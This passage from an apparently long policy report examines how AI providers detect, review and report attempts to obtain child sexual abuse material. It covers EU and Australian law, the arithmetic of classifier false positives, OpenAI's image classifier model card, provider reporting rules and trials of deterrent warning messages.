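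Company practice weakly supports the same conclusion. The companies that scan voluntarily under the exception are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a report for the German site netzpolitik.org. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. A court could still disagree. The answer is also different for an AI assistant inside a messaging app. If two people and a bot share an unencrypted group chat, the people are communicating with each other, so the ePrivacy rules protect what they write.

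### GDPR grounds for scanning and reporting

A standalone chatbot service still has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Its position is roughly that of messaging companies before December 2020, when the GDPR alone governed their scanning. Even if the July regulation applied to such a service, it would not supply a legal ground for processing the data. According to its preamble, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), the regulation lifts the confidentiality rules but leaves providers to find their own ground.

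Article 6 of the GDPR lists the possible grounds for processing personal data. A "legal obligation" must come from EU or member state law, so a company can't rely on the US section 2258A, even where that section makes a report mandatory. The ground for tasks in the public interest has the same limit. Consent is a poor fit because a user can withdraw it, and it is hard to argue that policing users is necessary to perform their contracts. A provider can rely on someone's "vital interests" when a child seems to be in danger, but not to justify checking everyone's prompts.

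This leaves legitimate interests, under which the company must show that it has a real need and that the user's rights do not outweigh it. The case for scanning is fairly strong, because the company's computers already process every word of a prompt to answer it. Reporting is much more serious, since it can give police the user's identity and words. It is far easier to justify for an explicit request that an employee has read than for a classifier's score alone. The July regulation's rule on human confirmation doesn't bind a standalone chatbot, but it would be a sensible standard to copy.

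Other parts of the GDPR make the legal basis less certain. Article 9 restricts the use of data about a person's sex life, and Article 10 allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. It is debatable whether an unproven suspicion counts as data about an offence, so a cautious lawyer would want a statute that authorises the processing.

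Providers also need a lawful way to send the report to the United States. Many American companies serve Europeans through a subsidiary, often in Ireland, which needs a legal mechanism, such as standard contractual clauses, to transfer data to its parent. A further transfer to NCMEC needs its own justification. The GDPR has exceptions for important reasons of public interest and for vital interests, but regulators read them narrowly, and they suit individual emergencies better than a steady flow of reports. In the preamble to the July regulation, EU lawmakers acknowledge that providers report to organisations outside the Union, and they make providers solely responsible for deciding with whom they can lawfully share data.

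EU law contains one reporting obligation that could apply. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell police promptly if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. If a chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is unsettled, a message about abuse of a real child could trigger this duty, and the provider would then have a legal obligation under Article 6. A request for a picture of an invented child would not normally qualify.

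### The proposed regulation and the dispute over it

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, the Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". The original version would have let authorities order scanning, even of encrypted messages, and required providers to report to a new EU Centre. The institutions had not agreed on a text by early December 2026. A sixth round of political talks ended in late September without a deal on scanning private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

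Governments and the Parliament disagree mainly about how broadly providers may search. At least nine countries want providers to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (anoni.net community, 2026). The Parliament insists on searches for known material only, aimed at individual users and approved by a judge (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). The negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, but Reuter writes that in a document leaked on 1 December, the Irish presidency of the Council proposes dropping the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The next talks are due on 8 December. If they fail, the interim exception continues until April 2028.

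Data-protection authorities have objected to the Commission's proposal from the start. In a joint opinion in July 2022, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that it could lead to indiscriminate scanning of almost everyone's communications. They also doubted that software could recognise new images or grooming accurately enough. Lawmakers accepted part of this criticism in the preamble to the July regulation, which describes voluntary scanning as an interference with the privacy of all users. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful because companies carry it out voluntarily. Breyer, who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600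 scientists have asked the EU to abandon it.

Child-protection bodies reply that the technology works and that delay harms children. The IWF wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. On 2 December 2026 it told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a prompt agreement, according to O'Keeffe's *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (2026). A coalition of children's rights groups wants the permanent law to cover grooming too. The Commission points to a more than 200-fold rise in reports of newly created abuse material over three years, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* (2026). The figure counts reports, so it partly reflects how hard companies look for such material.

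For typed prompts, the authorities' argument about accuracy is more convincing than the IWF's. The IWF defends hash matching, but a prompt cannot be matched to a known file, so a provider has to use the kind of classifier that the authorities distrust. The authorities' argument about confidentiality is weaker for prompts, because the company that runs a chatbot is a party to the conversation and isn't intercepting a message between two people.

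### Australia's standards

Australia's rules explicitly cover generative AI. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registered two industry standards in June 2024. One covers messaging, dating and gaming services, and the other covers "designated internet services", a broad category that includes apps, websites, file storage and some AI services. The second standard took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance with Online Safety Industry Standard* (2024).

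The second standard has a class called "high impact generative AI". The eSafety Commissioner (2024) defines it as services that let users generate material but lack sufficient controls to reduce the risk of extreme content, including abuse material. Examples include some "nudify" apps and pornography generators. The definition depends on the safeguards, so two services could run the same model and only the one with poor filters would be in the class. A mainstream chatbot that reliably refuses requests for extreme content would fall under the standard's more general rules. The standard also covers platforms where people upload models for others to use, which gives the regulator some influence over models that later run on private devices.

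Providers must notify Australia's eSafety Commissioner of some changes to features that could generate high impact material, and the Commissioner can demand their risk assessments. The Commissioner's guidance on the standards also covers notification of child sexual exploitation material. Providers must report material that points to a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia to the authorities as soon as practicable. A refused text request would seldom meet that test. Australia's search engine code also addresses AI-generated results. Codes that took effect in March 2026 cover AI companion chatbots, but they are mainly about keeping sexual content away from children.

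### A request typed in Germany

Suppose a user in Munich asks a standalone American image generator for a realistic sexual picture of an invented child. The user uploads nothing, and the system refuses.

Section 2258A applies to the provider wherever the user lives, so whether the company must report is as unsettled as it would be for a user in Ohio. The GDPR also applies, because the company offers its service to people in the EU. The company can rely on legitimate interests to scan the prompt and, if an employee reads it and finds it explicit, to send a report. It does not need the ePrivacy exception, because the user was not writing to another person. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is unlikely to apply, but it could if the user had named a niece and described abusing her. Neither the Australian standards nor the UK duty applies. British nationality would create a UK link, but the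 UK duty still would not apply because the generator is not a user-to-user service.

If the company reports the user, it will normally do so through NCMEC's CyberTipline, as American providers generally do. NCMEC can use the IP address to locate the user in Germany and forward the report to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which passes cases to the state police, in this case in Bavaria. The company could contact the BKA itself, but reporting through NCMEC also satisfies any US duty to report.

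German police may have a stronger legal basis than American police. Section 184b of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who "undertakes" to obtain child pornography that shows a real or realistic event, and the Code defines undertaking a crime to include attempting it. The section can therefore cover realistic images of invented children, and Germany has no equivalent of the *Ashcroft* ruling. A court would still have to decide whether a single refused prompt amounts to an attempt.

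The police will probably want more than the report contains, such as earlier prompts or payment details. Since August 2026 the EU's e-evidence regulation has allowed a German judge to order many providers that serve the EU to hand over stored content, usually within ten days, without going through the US government. The regulation covers services for which storing data is a defining feature, and an AI company could dispute whether a chatbot is such a service. If the company wins, the police must make a formal request to the US authorities, which is slower.

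## Detecting attempts and checking them before anyone is reported

To report a request like the one from Munich, a provider must first find it among millions of ordinary ones. Large services combine several automated methods because each suits a different kind of attempt, and employees then review some of what the software flags. When real attempts are rare, even accurate software flags many innocent people, so a provider needs a reliable second check before it gives anyone's name to the police.

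### How providers find attempts

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the dominant tool for hash matching. It makes "perceptual" fingerprints, which still match after ordinary changes to a picture, such as resizing. OpenAI recommends this kind of fingerprint to developers whose products handle images or video. Developers also need a list to compare against, and NCMEC supplies lists of known CSAM, other exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM. A match is strong evidence because trained staff have already examined the original image. But hash matching can't detect new images or typed requests, because they aren't on the lists.

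*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build an image classifier for new abuse material. Some developers train a model on confirmed abuse images, which most people cannot lawfully hold. Others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, which avoids the legal problem but misses abuse that lacks those signals. Buyers usually can't find out which approach a vendor took or how often the tool is wrong. Fewer than five such classifiers are on sale, and platforms that name their tool mostly use Google's Content Safety API or Safer, from the US nonprofit Thorn.

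Providers can run an image classifier on user uploads and model outputs. Checking outputs matters more as generators do more without the user's direction. The model described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can search the web and make several images from one prompt, so the prompt doesn't fully reveal what the images will show.

A provider needs a classifier that assesses the instruction and the picture together to catch a user who asks for an ordinary photograph of a child to be sexualised. Text classifiers are also the main automated way to catch typed requests and sexual roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. OpenAI also offers developers a moderation tool, but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and the company warns that the tool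 is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

Text is hard to judge one message at a time. A message that looks innocent alone may be clearly abusive when read with earlier messages, and a shocking one may be a survivor's account of her own childhood. Keyword lists are worse because they cannot distinguish a request for abuse material from a question about how to recognise abuse.

Some attempts become clear only when the provider connects requests across an account, as when a user rewords a request after each refusal. OpenAI's investigators look for banned users who return under new accounts. In November 2026 the company also began to exchange signals with other platforms through Lantern, a programme of the industry group Tech Coalition, according to Newsroom America. Account signals work best against persistent offenders and poorly against someone who tries once. They also require the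 provider to keep records of what users did, which conflicts with short retention, and a mistaken signal could affect a user on other services too.

OpenAI's reviewers read only what a classifier has flagged, so they can correct false alarms but do not see attempts the classifier missed.

In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026), the IWF's technology chief, argues that detection tools are "neither new nor experimental" and cannot be used for mass surveillance. That is a fair description of hash matching, but less so of software that interprets conversations. University of Bristol researchers, whose work appears in Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*, warned that others could repurpose child-protection tools to analyse private communications. To misuse hash matching, someone would have to change the list of fingerprints, whereas a system that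 reads everything people write is easier to redirect because it needs only a new category to look for.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Three measures describe how well a detection system works:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real attempts that the system flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent requests that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are real attempts.

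Vendors like to quote sensitivity, but a user who has just been flagged should care most about precision. It depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common real attempts are among all requests:

Precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In an invented example, a service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are real attempts, a base rate of one in 100,000. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 950 of the real attempts and misses 50. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 requests, or about 100,000 innocent ones. Precision is therefore 950 out of roughly 101,000, or about 0.9%. More than 99 in every 100 flags are wrong, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one innocent request in a thousand.

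A classifier that caught every attempt would still have a precision of only about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 9%.

Suppose the provider runs a second check on only the flagged requests. This check also catches 95% of real attempts, but it wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent requests that reach it, ten times the first check's false-alarm rate. Precision still rises to about 47%, because the second check sees far fewer requests and a larger share of them are real attempts. It also misses about 47 more real attempts.

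| Invented example | Real attempts flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 1% | about 903 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 20% | about 903 | about 20,000 | 4.3% |

The last row is there because two checks often make the same mistakes. If one image classifier wrongly flags a toddler's bath photo, another trained on similar pictures probably will too. A second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence, such as the conversation around the image.

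Real systems may do much better than the one in the example. According to Thorn's *2025 impact report*, its customers processed 415.3 billion files that year and found about 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, or one in 78,000. If that total includes every flag, the false-positive rate was at most about 0.0013%, even if all the flags were wrong. In the example, that rate would produce about 1,300 false flags and a precision of 42%. However, Thorn's figure is for files, and typed requests are usually harder to judge.

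A provider also has some control over these numbers because it sets the classifier score that triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more attempts but also flags more innocent people. Amazon accepted this trade-off when it scanned data for training AI.

### OpenAI's image classifier

Until recently, nobody outside the companies could do this arithmetic with real figures for a CSAM classifier. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a new image classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how it performs and where it fails. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety tools, has an interest in the launch because it built the classifier into Coop, its software for reviewing and reporting flagged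 content.

Besides its main score, the classifier gives a separate signal of whether the material may be AI-generated. This can help reviewers decide what to look at first, but it could do harm if it wrongly marks a photograph of a real child as synthetic and a reviewer leaves it for later. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier on images from past cases, under controlled access. OpenAI tested it on both photographs and AI-generated images and reported the trade-off between precision and recall.

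Results on such a test set are a poor guide to precision in daily use, as OpenAI acknowledges in the card. The usual reason is that abuse is much rarer among uploaded images than among test images. A hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99% if half the images showed abuse, but only 0.9% if one in 10,000 did.

OpenAI therefore also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. That could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%, and the difference matters a great deal to the people flagged. The comparison also doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed. The images came from ChatGPT, and other services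 may get different results, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a news summary.

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, but each measured something different:

- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
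- SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The figure from fal is a kind of precision, SafetyKit's is sensitivity, and a ban at invideo AI may rest on the company's own rules rather than on confirmed CSAM. The result from fal is the most useful for deciding whether to report automatically. Even among the classifier's highest-confidence flags, reviewers did not confirm 28% as new CSAM, though some of those may have been known images.

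*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images of children tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Lowering the threshold would catch more abuse images but also flag more innocent pictures of children of every race.

The cause of this gap is unclear. The Bristol researchers had already found that existing tools frequently underperform on victims from underrepresented backgrounds, so other vendors' classifiers may have similar unpublished gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that a classifier trained on another collection, such as the British police database, would probably perform differently. Two of them, François and Juliet Shen, work with ROOST, but they still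 criticize the gap bluntly.

OpenAI also reports in the card that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, who are the least able to tell anyone about abuse, and that it has not tested the classifier on video. The company calls for independent tests that would let buyers compare tools, and ROOST has started a study of the tools' accuracy. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC hold a secret set of verified images and test developers' models on it, so that no developer has to possess the material.

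None of this helps much with a refused text prompt, because the classifier works on images and companies have published far less about how often their text classifiers are wrong.

### People flagged by mistake

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's cloud, and two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, photos and phone number, which were all with Google. Google had reported him to NCMEC, and San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in his account, including his searches and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022, calling the father only Mark.

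Mark appealed to Google, explaining the infection on a form, but the company refused to restore his account and didn't tell him why. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had photographed his son for a paediatrician. Police cleared him too, but he didn't get his account back either.

A system can also correctly flag a file whose uploader meant no harm. In 2025 Mark Russo, a software developer, uploaded a public collection of images to Google Drive to test a program for detecting nudity. He did not know that the collection contained CSAM, and Google suspended his account. The company restored it after 404 Media, a technology site, asked about the case. In 2023 Jennifer Watkins, an Australian mother, lost access to her Google account after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bare bottom to YouTube. Google restored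 it only after The New York Times contacted the company.

A filter may also flag fiction writers for words that have nothing to do with abuse. In April 2021 the company behind AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model writes the story with the player, introduced a filter for sexual content involving minors. Players complained that mentioning an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it, and they were angry that staff might read stories they had thought were private.

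Survivors may describe abuse in detail when they ask a chatbot for help, and a doctor may ask about injuries in the same words an offender would use. If a classifier mistakes a survivor's disclosure for an attempt, the survivor could lose their account while asking for help, and the conversation might be sent to police. Companies have begun to treat such conversations separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses sexual exploitation or abuse.

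These cases suggest that publicity often works better than the appeal form. An American user has little recourse outside the company, since the immunity for CyberTipline reports covers most honest mistakes. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer a free complaints process that does not rely on software alone, and it lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. It is doubtful whether a private chatbot counts as a platform, but any provider could adopt the same rules voluntarily. At a minimum, a provider should tell the user what kind of violation it found, let someone other than the original reviewer decide the appeal, and send NCMEC a correction if the report was wrong.

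### Whether a person must review a flag before a report

US law does not require a person to review a flag before the provider reports it, although doing so can affect whether police later need a warrant to open the file. The new EU rules for messaging services require this review only for newly found images and suspected grooming. Providers disagree about how much review to do voluntarily.

The main reason to review flags before reporting anyone is that flags can be wrong. In the invented example, a provider that reported every flag from its first check would report about 100,000 innocent people to the police along with 950 offenders. NCMEC and the police could eventually identify the errors, but this would be harder for them than for the provider, which holds the whole conversation, because they often see only the file or a short extract. The GDPR also limits decisions made purely by software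 when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, as a police report plausibly does. OpenAI accepts, according to AiSeek, that a score alone cannot establish that an image shows abuse. It gives organisations access to its free classifier only if they have a way to review flagged content.

Opponents of mandatory review object first to the volume of flags. At one minute per flag, an employee would need about 42 full-time weeks to read the roughly 101,000 flags in the example, and a report about a child in danger might wait in the queue. Small companies may have no trained reviewer, and if they cannot report without one, they may stop looking for attempts. Supporters of review also tend to overlook the harm to privacy, since a stranger would read the private messages of 100,000 people who did nothing wrong.

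The work is hard on reviewers too. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the material they reviewed had damaged their mental health. Victims also suffer when more people see pictures of their abuse. Having several people verify each image reduces mistakes, but it increases this exposure and slows reviews, so more abuse material stays in circulation. Companies can reduce the harm by blurring images, limiting shifts and paying for counselling, but they cannot eliminate it.

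For known images, the case against mandatory review is convincing. Someone has already verified the original, so another viewing adds little beyond confirming that the fingerprints match, which a provider can test by sampling. For typed requests and new images, a person should look before the provider reports anyone. Automated second checks can make this workload manageable. In the invented example, a good second check leaves about 1,900 flags, or roughly 32 hours of reading at a minute each, and reviewers read far fewer innocent people's messages. They can start with flags that suggest a child is in immediate danger.

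Human reviewers can make mistakes. Google told Hill that its staff review flagged images and learn from medical experts to look for rashes and other problems, but that they don't consult a doctor about each case. Its reviewers misjudged the San Francisco father. They had a picture of a naked toddler but not the nurse's request that explained it. An AI company often has the explanation in the same conversation, and a reviewer should read enough of it to learn why the user sent the picture or asked the question.

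## Choosing between a refusal, a warning, a ban and a report

Once a reviewer confirms that a flagged attempt is real, the provider has to decide what happens to the user. If the user uploaded CSAM, or the system produced it, US law requires the provider to report it, so the provider chooses only what to do about the account. After a refused request, a roleplay or a written story, the provider has much more freedom, because the law is either unsettled or doesn't require a report. In September 2025 OpenAI promised to ban and report everyone who tried to generate CSAM. By November 2026 it was also warning some users and letting them back in after a day.

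### What each response achieves

The mildest response is to refuse and do nothing else. This does almost no harm to an innocent user, so it suits a clumsily worded request, but a determined user can try again a minute later.

A warning tells the user that the material is illegal, what may happen next and where to get confidential help. OpenAI's guide for developers lists warnings among the measures to add once a company has clear rules and a way for users to report problems. It also suggests limiting how quickly an account can send requests. A suspension makes the warning harder to ignore, but it inconveniences users flagged by mistake.

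Of these four responses, only a report can lead police to a child. A ban protects the service more than children, because the banned person can open an account elsewhere and the company no longer sees what they do.

The order of these steps can matter as much as the choice between them. A warning or ban alerts an abuser and gives them time to delete files before police arrive. If a reviewer suspects that a user is abusing a real child, the provider should report first and act on the account afterwards. OpenAI tells developers to contact the emergency services directly if a child faces imminent harm, and to choose in advance which employees can make these decisions.

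Providers have similar discretion over threats of violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement over such threats in the third quarter of 2026.

### How OpenAI's practice has changed

In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it banned and reported any user who "attempts to generate or upload" CSAM or child sexual exploitation material. Taken literally, this includes typed requests that the system refuses. For sexual stories and roleplay about minors, the company banned users but reported them only when the exchange involved apparent CSAM.

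These two rules overlap because "child sexual exploitation material" is a loose term that could include a sexual story about a child. The general rule would require a report for such a story, while the rule on fiction would not. The most sensible reading is that the rule on fiction prevails because it is more specific, so a user faced a ban for requesting either images or stories, but a report only for images.

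When a user was on another company's app, OpenAI notified the app's developer and gave it a chance to ban the user. If the developer failed to stop a persistent pattern of abuse, OpenAI banned the developer. Whether the user was banned therefore depended partly on a company that might have no child-safety staff.

OpenAI's November 2026 measures put several steps before a ban. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), ChatGPT shows a warning to users whose prompts seek material that sexualises children. Specialist support stays available during the 24-hour pause that follows. Newsroom America reports that repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions before any account closure or report.

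According to Newsroom America, the new measures make a report possible only after repeated violations. If they apply to the same attempts as the 2025 rule, the two are hard to reconcile, because under that rule one explicit request for abuse images was enough for a ban and a report. But OpenAI presents the measures as building on its existing work to "detect, block, and report abuse", which suggests that it did not mean to withdraw the earlier rule.

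An uploaded CSAM file still leads to an immediate report, since the law requires one. If the 2025 rule stands, an explicit request for a new abuse image or an instruction to sexualise a photograph of a real child also leads to one. The warnings would then be for vaguer requests and for people who use ChatGPT to look for existing material. Newsroom America's description fits this reading because it refers to attempts to "find" abusive material. Technopolis News' description is broader and could include a request to generate an image. If it does, OpenAI has become considerably more lenient towards a first typed request.

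A company has good reason to become more lenient if many of its flags are wrong, because a mistaken warning does far less damage than a mistaken report. But under a more lenient policy, a person who asks once, sees the warning and goes elsewhere may never come to the attention of the police. This risk is greater if OpenAI removes the conversation without keeping a copy.

### The rules at Anthropic, Google, xAI and Midjourney

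Other AI companies publish shorter rules, most of which call for reporting abusive material rather than a user's request for it. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy banned sexual content about minors, including in fiction and roleplay, and committed the company to reporting child exploitation to the authorities. That commitment clearly covers an uploaded image of abuse, but less clearly covers a written request that Claude, the company's chatbot, refuses.

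Google bans the use of its generative AI for content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation. Under its general policy on CSAM, Google reports the material to NCMEC, but the user's penalty can range from a warning to a restricted or disabled account, depending on how serious the violation is. The fathers whose medical photographs Google flagged lost their accounts, so a policy that allows lighter penalties doesn't guarantee them.

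xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits the sexualisation or exploitation of children. After the scandal over Grok's images in January 2026, X said that it also reports accounts "seeking" child sexual exploitation material to law enforcement "as necessary". The first word extends to people who only ask, but the last two leave the decision to the company.

Midjourney, an image generator, had the simplest rule in 2025. It prohibited all adult content and warned that violations could lead to a ban. A company that refuses all sexual images can block a request without judging the age of an invented person, but it has to make that judgment before it reports anyone, because its rule prohibits both lawful images of adults and CSAM.

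None of these policies specifies exactly what happens after a provider refuses a text request. Some vagueness is understandable, since a detailed schedule of penalties would let offenders work out how many attempts they could make. But a company could say whether it reports users for text requests alone, without revealing how it detects those requests.

### The case for reporting every attempt

The strongest reason to report an attempt is that it may be the only visible sign that someone is abusing a child. A man who abuses a relative at home may never share a file that hash matching could catch, but he may ask an AI system to sexualise her photograph.

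Research on convicted offenders makes this worry reasonable. In 2011, Seto, Hanson and Babchishin pooled studies of men who had committed online sexual offences, mostly involving CSAM. About 12% had an official record of a contact sexual offence. In the smaller group of studies that included self-reports, about 55% admitted to one. But these men had already come to the attention of the police or clinics, so the figures can't be applied to everyone who types an abusive request, many of whom may never have possessed CSAM.

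Reports also help because offenders move between services. One company cannot see what a user does on another's service, but NCMEC receives reports from all of them. An attempt that looks minor on its own may matter a great deal if another company has reported the same email address for trading images. Lantern provides some of this benefit without involving the police, but only for companies that take part.

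A rule to report everyone would also be simple, because reviewers would not have to guess which users are dangerous. They have little training to make that judgment and less evidence than police could obtain.

The evidence on what happens after a report is mixed. People interviewed for the 2024 Stanford study of the CyberTipline estimated that 5% to 8% of reports lead to an arrest. NCMEC's figures for 2025 imply that it escalated about one report in 400 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office found that nearly half of the roughly 206,000 reports it received from NCMEC in 2024 described nothing criminal under German law. But the UK's National Crime Agency has estimated that British work against online child abuse leads to about 800 arrests and protects about 1,200 children each month, and much of that work starts with reports from companies.

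These figures mostly concern reports with a file attached. NCMEC's public data do not separate out text-only attempts, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for them. The rate could be lower, since there is no illegal file to seize and less to justify a search. It could also be higher for some attempts, especially those that involve a photograph of a child the user knows. Until NCMEC separates the categories, the argument for reporting every text-only attempt depends on inference from other offenders.

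### The case against, and the replies

Reporting a typed request can expose someone to a police investigation over a few words. Supporters of reporting correctly reply that a report is only a tip and that police investigate before they accuse anyone, but the investigation of the San Francisco father included a warrant for his searches and location history. Providers can answer much of the objection by having a trained person read each request in context first and reporting only those whose meaning is plain, though some attempts would then go unreported.

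A stronger objection to reporting is that it may deter people from seeking help. A survivor who hears that ChatGPT reports users to the police may decide not to describe what happened to her. Someone who is attracted to children, has never offended and wants to keep it that way may also stay silent. Services for this group have good reason to promise confidentiality. Germany's Kein Täter werden ("don't become an offender") programme offers confidential therapy, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity, runs an anonymous helpline called Stop It Now.

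Supporters reply that a company can report requests for abuse material without reporting disclosures. The companies' joint guidance on disclosures suggests that the distinction is practical, but users seldom read policies closely enough to know about it. Some evidence suggests that people avoid lawful subjects when they fear surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government monitoring. Evidence about chatbots is scarce, so the size of the effect is a guess. A company can reduce the effect by explaining, in the warning and its help pages, that asking for help does not trigger a report.

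More reports also mean more work for police who are already short of time. Organisations that investigate these cases say they are finding it harder to keep up, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026), and OpenAI promotes its new classifier partly as a way to help them discard irrelevant images. Sending investigators thousands of ambiguous prompts would offset some of that benefit.

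NCMEC could store text-only reports at low priority and retrieve them only when a second report names the same person. This would preserve the main benefit of linking reports while adding little work for police. It would also create a database of people suspected because of what they wrote, most of whom would never be charged with anything. The system would need a deletion date, a way to correct errors, and a reporting form that marks text-only reports.

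Opponents also argue that strict reporting pushes offenders towards local models, where no company can see them. Some users will certainly move, but some people who would type a request into a familiar chatbot will not go to the trouble of installing and running a model. The argument also applies to bans, and even to refusals, so it is a weak reason to reject reporting in particular. It is a better reason to try to change users' minds while they are still using the provider's service.

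### Testing warnings on a fake website

Warnings are based on situational crime prevention, the theory that opportunity and circumstances, as well as character, affect whether people offend. On this view, a message that emphasizes the risk of being caught may stop someone who is only beginning to look for CSAM.

Researchers cannot offer people real abuse material, so a team led by Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor at the University of Tasmania, used lawful substitutes. The team built a working bodybuilding website called GetFit, placed fake advertisements for pornography on it, and promoted the site on social media to young Australian men. The researchers randomly sent visitors who clicked a fake advertisement either straight to a landing page or to a full-screen warning first. The landing page had "enter" and "exit" buttons, and the researchers counted how many people tried to enter.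 Those who did saw a message that the site was under maintenance. Visitors did not know they were in a study, and the researchers recorded no identifying details except IP addresses.

| Trial | What the advertisement offered | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Barely legal" pornography | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62% |
| 2022 | Free pornography for men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman | 528 | 60% | 38% to 43% |
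| 2024 | "Barely legal" pornography | 474 | about 75% | 35% to 47% |

*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) compared four warnings on a site offering "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger than they are. Two warnings described harm, either to viewers or to the women shown, and two described legal risk. The most effective was that the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. It cut the share of users who tried to enter from 73% to 48%. The warning that police can trace IP addresses worked nearly as well.

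In the trial reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), visitors saw a warning, endorsed by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. Of the men who saw only text, 43% tried to enter, compared with 38% of those who also saw a short animation in which a man uploads an image and is arrested.

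*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) is the trial most relevant to OpenAI's approach because it tested offers of help. The odds of turning away were about five times as high with a deterrent message as with no warning, and three to four times as high with either of two therapeutic messages. Adding a picture did not make the warnings more effective. A provider can therefore offer help and keep most of the deterrent effect.

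CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives warning messages its top rating, "Effective". The rating deserves some caution because it covers only one message from each of the first two trials, both run by the same team. Each trial had only a few hundred participants, and in each, more than a third of the men who saw a warning tried to enter anyway. The researchers measured a single click, so they could not tell whether a man who turned back looked for something similar that evening.

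### Warnings and a chatbot on Pornhub

A larger test took place on Pornhub, a real pornography site. In February 2021 it began to warn UK users who searched for terms that its owner, Aylo, associated with CSAM. In March 2022 the IWF added reThink, a simple chatbot that gave prewritten answers and referred users to Stop It Now. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) studied the results up to August 2023.

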